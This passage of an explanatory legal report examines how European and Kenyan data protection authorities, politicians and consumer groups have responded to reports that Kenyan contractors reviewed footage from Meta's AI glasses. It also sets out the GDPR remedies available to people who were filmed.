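The allegation that European footage went to Nairobi is closer to the WhatsApp case, because the crucial facts are missing. An authority could avoid that difficulty with a narrower order that requires Meta to pause human review of photos from the authority's own country until Meta explains who sees them and where. The authority would not have to prove that any photo went to Kenya, because Meta has confirmed human review without making an exception for Europeans. It would still have to show why the matter can't wait for the DPC, which gets harder the longer it waits to act.

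#### A route that does not go through Ireland

The G7 data protection authorities point to another law, the ePrivacy Directive, in their June 2026 compendium on smart glasses. They note that the glasses count as "terminal equipment" under this EU law, which generally requires consent before a company stores or reads information on someone's device. The one-stop-shop does not apply to the directive, so national regulators can enforce it themselves. France's authority, CNIL, used the French law implementing it to fine Facebook €60 million over cookies in a decision it published in January 2022.

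The directive does not require consent for access that is strictly necessary to provide a service the user has asked for. Sending Meta a photo of a radio to identify it should therefore not need consent. A regulator could argue that the exception no longer applies if Meta also collects the photo to improve its AI. Meta would answer that it collects the photo only once, for the wearer's question, and that the GDPR governs whatever happens on its servers afterwards. That is a serious objection, and no authority is known to have tested the argument on the glasses. In Sweden, the telecommunications regulator would have to bring such a case, because IMY does not enforce these rules.

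### What each authority did about the Nairobi footage

A data protection authority can send a company a letter requesting information, or open a formal inquiry into whether the company broke the law. It can establish a violation or impose a penalty only through a decision. Journalists have sometimes used "probe" for all three.

| Authority | Documented response | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
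| Ireland (DPC) | Wrote to Meta by 5 March | A letter; no formal inquiry announced |
| Sweden (IMY) | Commented on Meta's duties in March; advised wearers in August | Comment and advice |
| Italy (Garante) | None known in 2026 | None |
| United Kingdom (ICO) | Called the claims "concerning" and wrote to Meta | A letter |
| Kenya (ODPC) | Confirmed an investigation on 31 March | An investigation; no findings known |

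#### Ireland

Figueiredo and Brandstätter (2026) reported on 5 March in *Meta faces UK, EU privacy scrutiny after report on AI glasses* that the Irish and British authorities had written to Meta to ask about its privacy safeguards. Ireland's Data Protection Commission has not published its letter or Meta's reply.

The lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence, though not proof, that there is no inquiry, because the DPC tends to announce inquiries into large technology companies quickly. On 16 February 2026, less than two weeks before the Swedish report, it notified the social network X of an inquiry into sexualised images that people had made with X's Grok AI model. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced that inquiry the next day and named the provision of Irish law it was using. According to European Business Magazine's *EU Opens Formal Investigation Into X Over Grok’s Sexualised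 AI Deepfakes* (2026), the inquiry covers lawful processing, data protection by design and impact assessments. An inquiry into the glasses could cover the same subjects.

The X case was easier to start, though, because the images were on a public platform. Meta and Sama hold the records of what the annotators in Nairobi saw, so it was reasonable for the DPC to begin by asking Meta what had happened. But it is hard to see why, nine months later, the public still doesn't know whether Meta answered.

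#### Sweden and Italy

IMY told the Swedish newspapers that it had not reviewed the glasses. According to The Decoder, its lawyer Petra Wierup said that if Meta is the controller, data protection must extend to subcontractors in third countries and must not become weaker there. This is one of the few public comments by a European authority that deals directly with sending footage to Kenya, but Wierup was describing Meta's duties in general and did not find that Meta had neglected them.

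IMY later issued advice to wearers, which it last updated on 7 August. It warns that manufacturers often want to use recordings to train AI, and that their terms can be hard to understand. It also warns that the glasses can reveal where the wearer is, and so where the people on camera are. IMY advises wearers to avoid filming anything that they or others would not want shared. This is sensible, but it would not have helped the wearer in Gothenburg, who did not know that the guest was in the photo. The advice does not mention contractors or Kenya.

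Italy's authority, the Garante, was more active in 2021, when Facebook launched the first Ray-Ban camera glasses. The Garante said it started a formal procedure with the DPC to get answers from Facebook. Facebook and Luxottica then asked to meet the Garante and offered to work with it. This shows how an authority that is not the lead can use the one-stop-shop to question a company. The Garante does not appear to have announced anything similar about the Nairobi footage.

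#### The United Kingdom

Britain has left the EU, so its Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) does not have to wait for Ireland's regulator. It can investigate Meta's treatment of people in Britain under British law and fine the company itself.

Little is known about what the ICO has done since writing to Meta. Someone requested its correspondence with the company about smart glasses, and the ICO's *IC-487988-F4L7* (2026), an entry dated 30 March in its public log of such requests, lists the outcome as "Information withheld" without giving a reason. Regulators often keep correspondence confidential while they are still examining a matter, but the refusal alone doesn't show that the ICO was still examining this one.

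#### Kenya

The Oversight Lab, a civil society organisation, petitioned Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner on 6 March. More than 150 organisations and individuals signed a letter supporting the petition. In a reply dated 31 March, the office confirmed that it had begun investigating and promised to publish its findings, according to The Standard's *Data Protection Commission launches probe into Ray-Ban Meta glasses* (2026). No findings are publicly known.

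Nation's *Kenya joins UK, US in probing controversial Ray-Ban Meta AI glasses* says Kenya's data protection office opened the investigation on its own initiative. That gives the office more freedom over what to examine than if it were only deciding a complaint. The headline overstates how far the British response had progressed, because the documented British step was a letter.

It is unclear how much the investigation will reveal about European footage. The Oversight Lab was worried about mass surveillance, covert recording and the use of Kenyans' data to train Meta's AI. Kenyans were also dealing with a scandal that broke in February, over a Russian man who had secretly recorded intimate encounters with women in Kenya and other African countries. An investigation could address all of this without examining where the images viewed at Sama came from.

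The office says it is looking particularly at the training of Meta's AI, and Kenyan law covers data that Sama processed in Nairobi, so it could ask for Sama's task logs. Now that Sama is in liquidation, securing those logs soon may be the most useful thing any regulator could do, and the logs could also help the DPC.

### Pressure from politicians

Erik Slottner, Sweden's civil minister, demanded answers soon after the report. According to WeeTracker's *Meta’s Smart Glasses Send Intimate User Footage To Kenyan Contractors, Investigation Finds* (2026), Slottner warned that intimate images combined with location data could endanger people. A minister can press Meta publicly but cannot order IMY to investigate, because the GDPR requires data protection authorities to be independent.

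Members of the European Parliament sent the European Commission a priority question, P-000903/2026, on 4 March. WeeTracker counted 17 members from four political groups. The revised text of the question from Dibrani and colleagues lists 35 members, most of them Social Democrats, and one supporter. The members asked what the Commission would do, together with national authorities, to make Meta comply with the GDPR, especially its rules on consent and international transfers. They also asked it to assess how any proposed changes to the GDPR would affect people's privacy.

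Under Parliament's rules, the Commission should answer a priority question within three weeks, but no published answer is known. The Commission may have missed the deadline or sent an answer that attracted no attention.

The Commission's other statements suggest that it would point to existing law. Asked about smart glasses after some countries had begun to act independently, its spokesperson Markus Lammert said that the EU already has a "robust legal framework". According to Eunews, Lammert added that data protection authorities are responsible for enforcing it. Soares reports that Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, also expressed confidence in the existing rules at a meeting of ministers around the start of December. Virkkunen accepted that safeguards are needed, and said that the glasses' benefits for medicine and disabled people do not exempt them from EU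 law.

Lammert is right about who enforces the GDPR, since the Commission cannot fine Meta under it. The Commission could take a member state to the Court of Justice for failing to enforce the law properly, but this would be a slow and drastic response to one case. Italian members of the European Parliament wrote to the DPC, which is more likely to get results because the DPC can investigate Meta, though their letter does not oblige it to.

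By June, politicians had turned their attention to covert filming. After reports that men had filmed women in the street to promote seduction coaching, members of the liberal Renew group put their own question to the Commission. Rolland-Calligaro (2026) reported in *Filmed by Meta's glasses without their knowledge* that one of them called for guidance from the Commission and the EDPB. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have since asked for a coordinated EU position. According to Soares, they cited the risks of facial recognition, weak protection for bystanders and new forms of gender violence. These risks are serious, but a coordinated position on them could still fail to address human review.

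### The wider guidance on smart glasses

#### France and the G7

CNIL announced an action plan on smart glasses in June. It intended to work on the legal and technical questions with other European authorities in the EDPB, talk to French bodies outside data protection, and discuss the subject at its events. The plan is not an investigation of Meta. CNIL's advice to wearers included telling people nearby and switching the glasses off wherever they would have to switch off a phone. Its warning is mainly about people recording others almost invisibly and does not mention contractors or transfers abroad.

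CNIL also chaired the G7 data protection authorities in 2026 and made smart glasses one of their priorities. Their compendium comes closest to addressing the Swedish report. The authorities mention workers who may view extremely intimate footage in the introduction and again when describing the American class action. They also warn that a company needs the right legal grounds to reuse recordings for AI, but they do not discuss sending footage to another country.

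The compendium records little enforcement. It lists three supervisory activities: the ICO's acceptance of an augmented reality app into a testing programme in 2024, CNIL's plan to raise the subject with other authorities, and a study that the EDPB had commissioned. It does not list the ICO's letter to Meta.

Many of the positions the G7 authorities cite are also old. Meta had more than a decade to prepare for the warning about reusing recordings, which comes from an opinion the EU's authorities issued in 2014, when few people had seen smart glasses.

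#### Germany and Luxembourg

The Hamburg authority has been the most critical of Meta. In a September report that MLex summarises, it concluded that Meta usually lacks a legal basis for AI training. If so, Meta will struggle to justify showing pictures to annotators for that purpose. But the report is an analysis and does not order Meta to do anything, and its main conclusions do not concern Kenya.

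A week earlier, Hamburg's state parliament had called for a ban on smart glasses on the city's public transport and in its swimming pools. Such a ban would not cover photos that wearers take at home.

Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, published guidance on smart glasses in August for the public, professionals and organisations. According to its announcement, *Getting a clearer picture of smart glasses*, the guidance covers the duties of manufacturers and suppliers as well as good habits for wearers. The announcement does not single out human review or data transfers.

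#### The EDPB's statement

Brandstätter and Howse (2026) reported in *EU privacy regulators eye common approach to risks of AI-enabled smart glasses* on 7 August that the EU's data protection authorities were preparing a joint statement. The EDPB adopted it on 13 October.

The statement is not binding. The EDPB calls it "preliminary reflections", and it neither decides a case against Meta nor requires the DPC to open one. The EDPB could later issue more detailed guidelines, usually after public consultation. Those would not be formally binding either, but a company that ignored them would find it harder to justify its conduct to an authority. The sociological study that the EDPB published on the same day has even less official weight, because it does not necessarily reflect the EDPB's views.

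The statement is still useful in the Meta case because the authorities that could object to a draft Irish decision now agree on some of the law. Meta can no longer expect them to accept that everything depends on the wearer.

When it announced the statement, the EDPB focused on recordings that people don't notice. Its chair, Anu Talus, called for warnings that are "reliable, hard to ignore, and always up to date". The announcement does not mention contractors or transfers, but its reminder about new uses of data also applies to human review for product improvement.

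#### The Dutch advice

On 19 November, the Dutch Data Protection Authority went further than the EDPB. After examining six models, it advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use at the moment. According to Soares, it also urged venue owners to ban the glasses in their house rules.

The Dutch authority's advice is not binding, so shops can still sell the glasses and people can still wear them. The Irish authority leads on Meta, but the Dutch authority doesn't need its permission to advise Dutch consumers, nor does a café owner need it to ban the glasses from the café. The eyewear chain Hans Anders had already stopped selling Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the Netherlands and Belgium in October, so the advice cannot have caused that decision.

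House rules protect people from being filmed in a café, but they can't stop a contractor from seeing a photo that Meta already has. Customers who decide against the glasses may still be filmed when they visit friends who own a pair. As Soares describes it, the advice covers neither human review nor Kenya.

### What sanctions Meta could face

If the DPC found a breach, Article 58 of the GDPR would let it reprimand Meta, order it to change its practices, or ban some of the processing temporarily or permanently. For example, it could ban human review of photos captured when users ask the assistant about what the camera sees, but leave the assistant running. It could also order Meta to delete data or stop sending data to a country outside the European Economic Area.

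In its 2024 opinion on AI models, the EDPB accepted that an authority may order a company to delete a dataset that it used unlawfully, or even the model trained on it, if that is proportionate. An authority would find it hard to defend deleting a whole model over a few intimate photos as proportionate, but it could defend an order to delete the photos themselves.

The GDPR has two ceilings for fines on large companies, both based on worldwide turnover in the financial year before the decision. For Meta, that means the whole group's revenue. Meta reported about $201 billion for 2025.

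| Possible breach | Ceiling | Amount for Meta, based on 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No legal basis, unlawful use of special-category data, too little information, or an unlawful transfer | 4% of turnover | About $8 billion |
| No impact assessment, poor control of the contractor, or weak security | 2% of turnover | About $4 billion |

If several breaches concern the same or linked processing, the total fine cannot exceed the maximum for the most serious breach. For a decision in 2027, that maximum would be based on Meta's 2026 revenue.

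Actual fines have been much lower than the ceiling. The largest GDPR fine to date, the €1.2 billion imposed on Meta in 2023, was about 1.1% of the company's revenue for the previous year. Authorities must consider how serious a breach was, how long it lasted, how many people it affected and whether the company acted deliberately. If only a few European photos reached Nairobi, a fine close to $8 billion would be disproportionate. A finding that Meta had shown contractors millions of photos without a legal basis would be much more serious, wherever the contractors worked.

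An order to stop could matter more to Meta than a fine. The company can pay a billion euros, but if it could no longer use what Europeans show its assistant, it would have to redesign how it improves the assistant. TikTok's appeal suggests that companies worry more about such orders than about fines. TikTok persuaded the Irish courts to suspend the orders about its data transfers long before they had decided on the fine.

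### Whether the authorities have been too slow

Data protection authorities sent their first letters quickly. Their response in the following months is harder to defend, because someone who used the glasses in Sweden in 2025 still cannot find out from any authority whether contractors in Kenya may have seen their photos.

No authority has publicly explained the pace of its work on the Nairobi footage. The closest thing to an explanation is the Data Protection Commission (DPC)'s general account of how it supervises AI companies. In May 2025 the DPC said it had been "engaging intensively" with leading companies for two years, and that several had added safeguards before launching products in the EU. It added that the law on such new technology remains complicated, and that talking to companies ensures they understand what is required.

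That approach can work. In 2024 the DPC's concerns led Meta to pause its AI training on public posts for almost a year, without a fine or a formal decision. An inquiry would probably have taken longer to achieve as much, and companies appeal against decisions, as TikTok did. But Meta had told the DPC about its training plans beforehand, whereas contractors were already looking at the pictures from the glasses. Advice about future safeguards also does not establish whether Meta broke the law in 2025.

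The one-stop-shop explains only part of the delay. IMY and the Garante have to work through Ireland or meet the strict conditions for urgent measures. The ICO doesn't have to do either, yet it hasn't published any conclusions. A shortage of evidence may matter more, since all these authorities depend on records that Meta and Sama hold. They therefore have reason to demand those records early, particularly from a contractor that is closing down.

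A new EU regulation should speed up cross-border cases from April 2027. It will generally give lead authorities 15 months to investigate and send a draft decision to the other authorities involved, with extensions for complicated cases. The deadline does not require an authority to open an investigation.

The DPC could answer much of the criticism without opening an inquiry, by publishing a statement on the glasses like the one it issued on public posts. It could say whether contractors outside the EU have viewed European wearers' photos and whether they still do.

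## What a person who was filmed can do

The wearer in Gothenburg and the overnight guest have the same legal rights against Meta, but Meta can find the wearer's pictures through the wearer's account, while the guest must first suspect that a picture exists. Either can go straight to an authority or a court, but it usually makes sense to start with a request to Meta, which is free.

| Step | Time limit | What it can yield | Main obstacle for a bystander |
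|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the data (Article 15) | Meta has one month, or three if the request is complicated | A copy of the picture and the names of the companies that received it | Meta may be unable to find the picture |
| Ask for deletion or object (Articles 17 and 21) | The same | Deletion, or an end to further use | A trained model may keep what it learned |
| Complain to an authority (Article 77) | The authority has three months to report on progress | An investigation, an order or a fine | No money for the person who complained |
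| Sue (Article 79) | National law sets the deadline | A court order against Meta | Cost, and evidence that only Meta has |
| Claim compensation (Article 82) | National law sets the deadline | Money | The person has to prove harm |

### Asking Meta for the picture

Under Article 15, anyone can ask Meta whether it holds their personal data and get a copy, without giving a reason. Meta must also explain what it uses the data for, how long it will keep them and what safeguards cover any transfer to a third country.

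The most useful thing to ask Meta in an access request is who received the picture. Meta can describe its contractors by category in a privacy policy, but in *Österreichische Post* (2023) the Court of Justice held that a company answering an access request must name the actual recipients, unless it cannot identify them or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. If an annotator at Sama opened the picture, an accurate answer would have to name Sama.

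A person could also ask when someone opened the picture. In *Pankki S* (2023), an employee and customer of a bank in Finland wanted to know which colleagues had looked at his customer data. The Court held that he could learn the dates and purposes of those searches, though normally not the colleagues' names. A European wearer who got this information from Meta could show whether at least one European picture went to Nairobi. No wearer is known to have published such an answer.

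Wearers can ask specifically for the photos taken when they asked a question about what the camera saw, which don't appear in the camera roll, and for any labels that annotators added. Meta may hide other people in the copies, because Article 15 does not let one person's access harm another person's rights.

The guest's request is much harder to answer. Under Article 11, a company that can't identify someone in its data doesn't have to fulfil their request unless they supply enough information to identify them. The guest could send Meta a photo of their face, but Meta would then have to run face recognition on other people's pictures to find a match. That would create biometric data about many people who had made no request, so Meta would have a good reason to refuse. The search would also fail if Meta had already blurred the guest's face.

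It would be more practical for the guest to give Meta the wearer's name and the approximate time, so that Meta could look for the question about the radio. The wearer could also make the request, if willing. A passenger on a tram who knows neither the wearer's name nor whether the glasses took a picture has no realistic way to find one.

### Deleting the picture and objecting to its use

Anyone considering a lawsuit should ask for access to the footage before asking for its deletion, because the footage may be the only proof that Meta had it. Article 18 of the GDPR lets a person ask a company to keep data for a legal claim and not use it for anything else.

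Under Article 17, Meta must delete a picture if it used the picture unlawfully or no longer needs it. Article 19 also requires Meta to tell every recipient about the deletion, including any contractor that still has a copy, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

People can also object under Article 21 of the GDPR to Meta using footage of them to train AI, and being undressed in the footage should be sufficient grounds. Meta would then normally have to stop using it for training. The Digital Omnibus may change this right.

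Neither right works well once Meta has trained a model on the picture. Training slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, in response to each example. The picture's influence is spread across the parameters and mixed with that of many other pictures, so an engineer cannot delete it as a separate file. No company is likely to rebuild a model for one guest. "Unlearning" methods, which require less computation, try to reduce a picture's influence, but it is hard to verify that they have worked.

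A single photo among millions will often leave nothing recoverable in the model, so the copy on Meta's servers is probably the greater danger to the guest. The guest may have a right to deletion from the model only if it still contains personal data.

Someone who wants to keep their data out of a model therefore has to act before the model is trained. Hogan Lovells' *User v. Meta Platforms (Rechtbank Amsterdam)* describes how one Dutch user managed this in June 2025. He objected to Meta combining his Facebook and Instagram data with data from its other services, including for AI training, and argued that Meta's opt-out was not enough. An Amsterdam court barred Meta from using the data until the main case was decided, largely because that use could not be undone. The court did not rule on whether Meta's plan was legal.

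The order helps wearers more than bystanders. Meta can exclude one user's account from training, but the guest has no account to exclude.

### Complaining to the national authority

A person who was filmed can complain for free to the data protection authority where they live or work, or where the alleged breach took place. For someone in Gothenburg, that is Sweden's authority, IMY, and it would normally involve Ireland's Data Protection Commission. If the authority doesn't report on the progress or outcome of the complaint within three months, the person can take the authority to court.

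A complaint is useful mainly because an authority can demand records that the person filmed will never see. Any fine goes to the state, not to that person. In *Land Hessen* (2024), the Court of Justice also held that an authority doesn't have to impose a fine or another measure for every breach it finds, if none is needed to put things right.

A person who was filmed has a stronger complaint if Meta ignored their access request than if they only suspect that the footage was sent to Nairobi. They can prove the ignored request with a dated email, and the data protection authority can order Meta to answer without first finding out where the footage went.

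### Suing Meta

Under Article 79, the guest can sue Meta in Ireland or in the country where the guest lives, without waiting for an authority to finish its work. A Swedish court could therefore hear the case.

National law partly determines what the court can order. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the GDPR doesn't itself give people who aren't asking for deletion a right to an order against future breaches, but that countries may provide one.

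Sweden generally allows ten years for a claim, while Germany usually allows three, counted from the end of the year in which the person learned of the claim. The guest has time, but Meta may delete its logs sooner. Cost is a more immediate problem, because the loser of a Swedish civil case normally pays the winner's legal costs, though the rules for small claims limit that risk.

### Compensation for fear and loss of control

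Article 82 of the GDPR allows people to claim compensation for both financial loss and non-material damage, such as distress. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), a case about political profiling by the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that a claimant must show a breach of the GDPR, actual damage, and a causal link between them. The court also held that the damage does not have to be serious.

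A person's fear that their data will be misused can count as damage if a national court finds the fear well founded. The Court accepted this in December 2023, in a case about hackers who had stolen data from Bulgaria's tax agency. In another case in October 2024, it held that even a brief loss of control over data can be enough if the person shows that they suffered damage from it, however slight.

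The guest's main difficulty is that they can't prove an annotator saw the picture. Two other judgments from 2024 show how much this matters:

- In *PS GbR*, a tax adviser had sent a couple's tax return to their old address, where the new occupants opened the envelope. Nobody could establish what they had read. The Court held that the couple's fear of disclosure could be enough, provided they proved the fear and its negative consequences.
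- In *MediaMarktSaturn*, shop staff gave a customer's documents to the wrong person and got them back within about half an hour. The Court held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not justify compensation when it is clear that the other person never learned what the documents contained.

A guest who has obtained a copy of their picture from Meta would have a reasonable case, especially if Meta would not say whether anyone had reviewed it. Someone who has only read about footage being reviewed in Nairobi and remembers visiting a friend who has the glasses has a much weaker case. Their fear may be sincere, but there may have been no picture and therefore no breach.

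Awards vary widely. In November 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for the mere loss of control over data scraped from Facebook. In January 2025, the EU's General Court awarded a man €400 because the European Commission had caused his IP address to be sent to Meta in the United States without proper safeguards. The court applied a parallel law for EU institutions, but the case shows that an unlawful transfer can lead to compensation. In July 2025, a court in Leipzig awarded a Facebook user €5,000 over Meta's tracking on other websites and apps. A picture of someone undressing should lead to a larger award than an IP address, but courts can't increase the amount to punish Meta because compensation is meant to make up for harm.

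### How organisations can act for many people

Few people will sue a large company for a few hundred euros. Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person who was filmed authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, and to claim compensation where national law allows it. Countries may also let such organisations complain or sue without anyone's authorisation, though not for compensation. This second option suits bystanders, because an organisation can challenge a practice without finding a person who knows that the glasses filmed them.

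The German consumer federation, Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), helped establish this right in an earlier case against Meta. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that Germany could let the federation sue without a mandate and without identifying specific victims. In 2024 it added that the federation could base such a case on a company's failure to inform people. The case was about a page of games that Facebook offered in 2012, and the federation won in March 2025.

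The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 lets approved organisations seek both court orders and compensation for consumers over breaches of many EU laws, including the GDPR. In Sweden, people have to join a compensation case to be included, whereas Dutch law can include residents of the Netherlands unless they opt out. It is unclear whether the directive helps a guest who was filmed, since the guest bought nothing from Meta and may not count as a consumer.

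Recruitment Matters' *Meta ontvangt cease and decist brief van noyb* (2025) reports that noyb wrote to Meta in May 2025 about its training on public posts and warned that damages in such a case could reach billions. The arithmetic is possible, since €100 for each of ten million people makes €1 billion. But noyb was trying to persuade Meta to settle, and each claimant would still need to have suffered damage.

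Organisations also have to show that they represent the people concerned. La Gro's *WAMCA Supreme Court ruling* (2026) describes a Dutch case against Oracle and Salesforce over the data of ten million internet users. In July 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court held that a group claiming compensation on that scale needs genuine support from those users. Such support would be hard to collect from bystanders, because most do not know they were filmed.

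Emergency court cases can also fail. Pesch (2025) reports in *AI hot mess* that two organisations failed in German courts to stop Meta from training AI on public posts. The consumer association lost in Cologne, and the other organisation lost in Schleswig, where the court saw no urgency.

### The Dutch and German cases

The European cases below rest mainly on covert filming, product design, advertising and missing information. None depends on the Nairobi reports, and all would still stand if every clip that Sama's annotators saw had come from North America. The Dutch claim about AI training comes closest to the Swedish investigation, but it concerns what Meta may do with footage, wherever its reviewers work. In the United States, the *Levian v Meta and Luxottica complaint* (2026) relies directly on the contractors' accounts, as does the class action by Bartone and Canu.

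| Who is acting | Against whom | What they want | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumentenbond | Meta and EssilorLuxottica | Changes to the glasses, no AI training on the footage, and no sales until then | Hearing held on 26 November; ruling expected by 24 December |
| Offlimits and The Firewall | Meta and EssilorLuxottica | A sales ban and changes to glasses already sold | Same hearing |
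| German consumer federation | Luxottica | Information for buyers about data protection | Lawsuit announced on 24 November |
| German consumer federation | Meta | An end to the advertising and design it objects to | Proceedings begun; reports differ on whether it has sued |
| HateAid | Managers at Meta, the eyewear companies and retailers | Prosecution | Preliminary check by prosecutors announced in August |

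#### Amsterdam

The Dutch case is a *kort geding*, a fast procedure for provisional orders. Offlimits fights online sexual abuse, and The Firewall is a journalism organisation that campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Nieuws.nl's *Meta-bril voor rechter* (2026) reports that the two groups and the Consumentenbond first made separate demands to Meta, then asked the court to hear their cases together.

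The Consumentenbond relies on privacy law, while the other two campaigners argue that the glasses breach Dutch criminal law on filming people without consent, according to Darroch (2026), in *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses*. The Consumentenbond had tested the glasses itself and found that wearers could fairly easily film people unnoticed, according to IO+'s *Consumer Association warns* (2026).

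The most detailed account of the hearing is a Reuters report, which IT之家 summarised in Chinese in *因隐私问题，荷兰多个组织要求法院叫停Meta智能眼镜销售* (2026). Offlimits' lawyer, Karlijn Han, said people had used the glasses to film secretly in changing rooms, hotel rooms and hospitals. The claimants asked for a penalty of €100,000 a day for each defendant, capped at €100 million. Meta earned roughly $550 million a day in 2025, so the daily penalty would matter less to it than the sales ban.

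Meta's lawyer, Bastiaan Kemp, argued that a manufacturer isn't responsible for every deliberate misuse, and that the demands amounted to a product recall. EssilorLuxottica said it neither processes nor has access to the footage. Meta also argued that a ban was a matter for politicians or the regulator (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming*). That argument has some support, since in September the Dutch government saw no reason for a general ban, and the Dutch data protection authority doesn't consider a general ban the solution.

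But courts in Amsterdam have ordered Meta to change its products before. The *Arrest in hoger beroep* (2026), an appeal judgment in a case by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, describes a lower court's order that Meta make feeds without profiling easy to reach on Facebook and Instagram. The penalty was also €100,000 a day, but capped at €5 million. Banning the sale of a whole product is a much bigger step than making a setting easier to reach.

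Kemp also denied that Meta processes footage from the glasses in Europe or unlawfully trains AI on it. If IT之家's summary is accurate, the first denial is hard to reconcile with Meta's European policy, under which Meta collects a picture whenever a wearer asks about something in view. Kemp may have meant only ordinary recordings that stay on the phone. The Firewall's *Weg met die vunzige 'gluurbril' van Meta* errs in the other direction by claiming that Meta immediately sucks images and sound into its cloud. If the judges address the training claim, they will have to distinguish recordings that stay on the phone from pictures that Meta collects, which would be useful to wearers even if the sales ban fails.

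#### The German consumer federation

The federation Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband announces in the headline of its press release *Smart Glasses* (2026) that it is suing both Meta and Ray-Ban. Bergt (2026) reports more precisely in *Nutzung von Smart Glasses* that the federation had sued the company behind Ray-Ban and was planning to sue Meta.

A German consumer protection organisation suing Meta argues that the sellers should have warned buyers that they can't fully comply with data protection law when using the glasses in public and could face penalties from regulators, according to IT之家's *德国消费者保护组织起诉Meta，指控摄像头智能眼镜销售违反法规* (2026). The organisation also objects to Meta's advertising and to the recording light, which it considers too hard to see.

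The argument about buyers depends on what the household exemption covers. If it covers filming strangers for private use, as IMY's advice suggests, many wearers are not breaking the GDPR and need no such warning. The case could therefore lead to a court ruling on a question the authorities disagree about. The case would help the guest in Gothenburg less, because a notice in an online shop informs the buyer but not the people the buyer visits.

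#### HateAid's criminal complaint

Reuters' *German advocacy group lodges criminal complaint over Meta AI glasses* reports that a cybercrime unit of prosecutors in Frankfurt confirmed receiving HateAid's complaint under the Telecommunications, Digital Services and Data Protection Act. The unit said it would check whether there were grounds for a fuller investigation. It described this check as routine, so the check gives little indication of how strong the case is.

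A conviction could punish managers and make the glasses harder to sell in Germany, but a person who was filmed would still have to ask Meta under Article 15 of the GDPR whether it has a picture of them.
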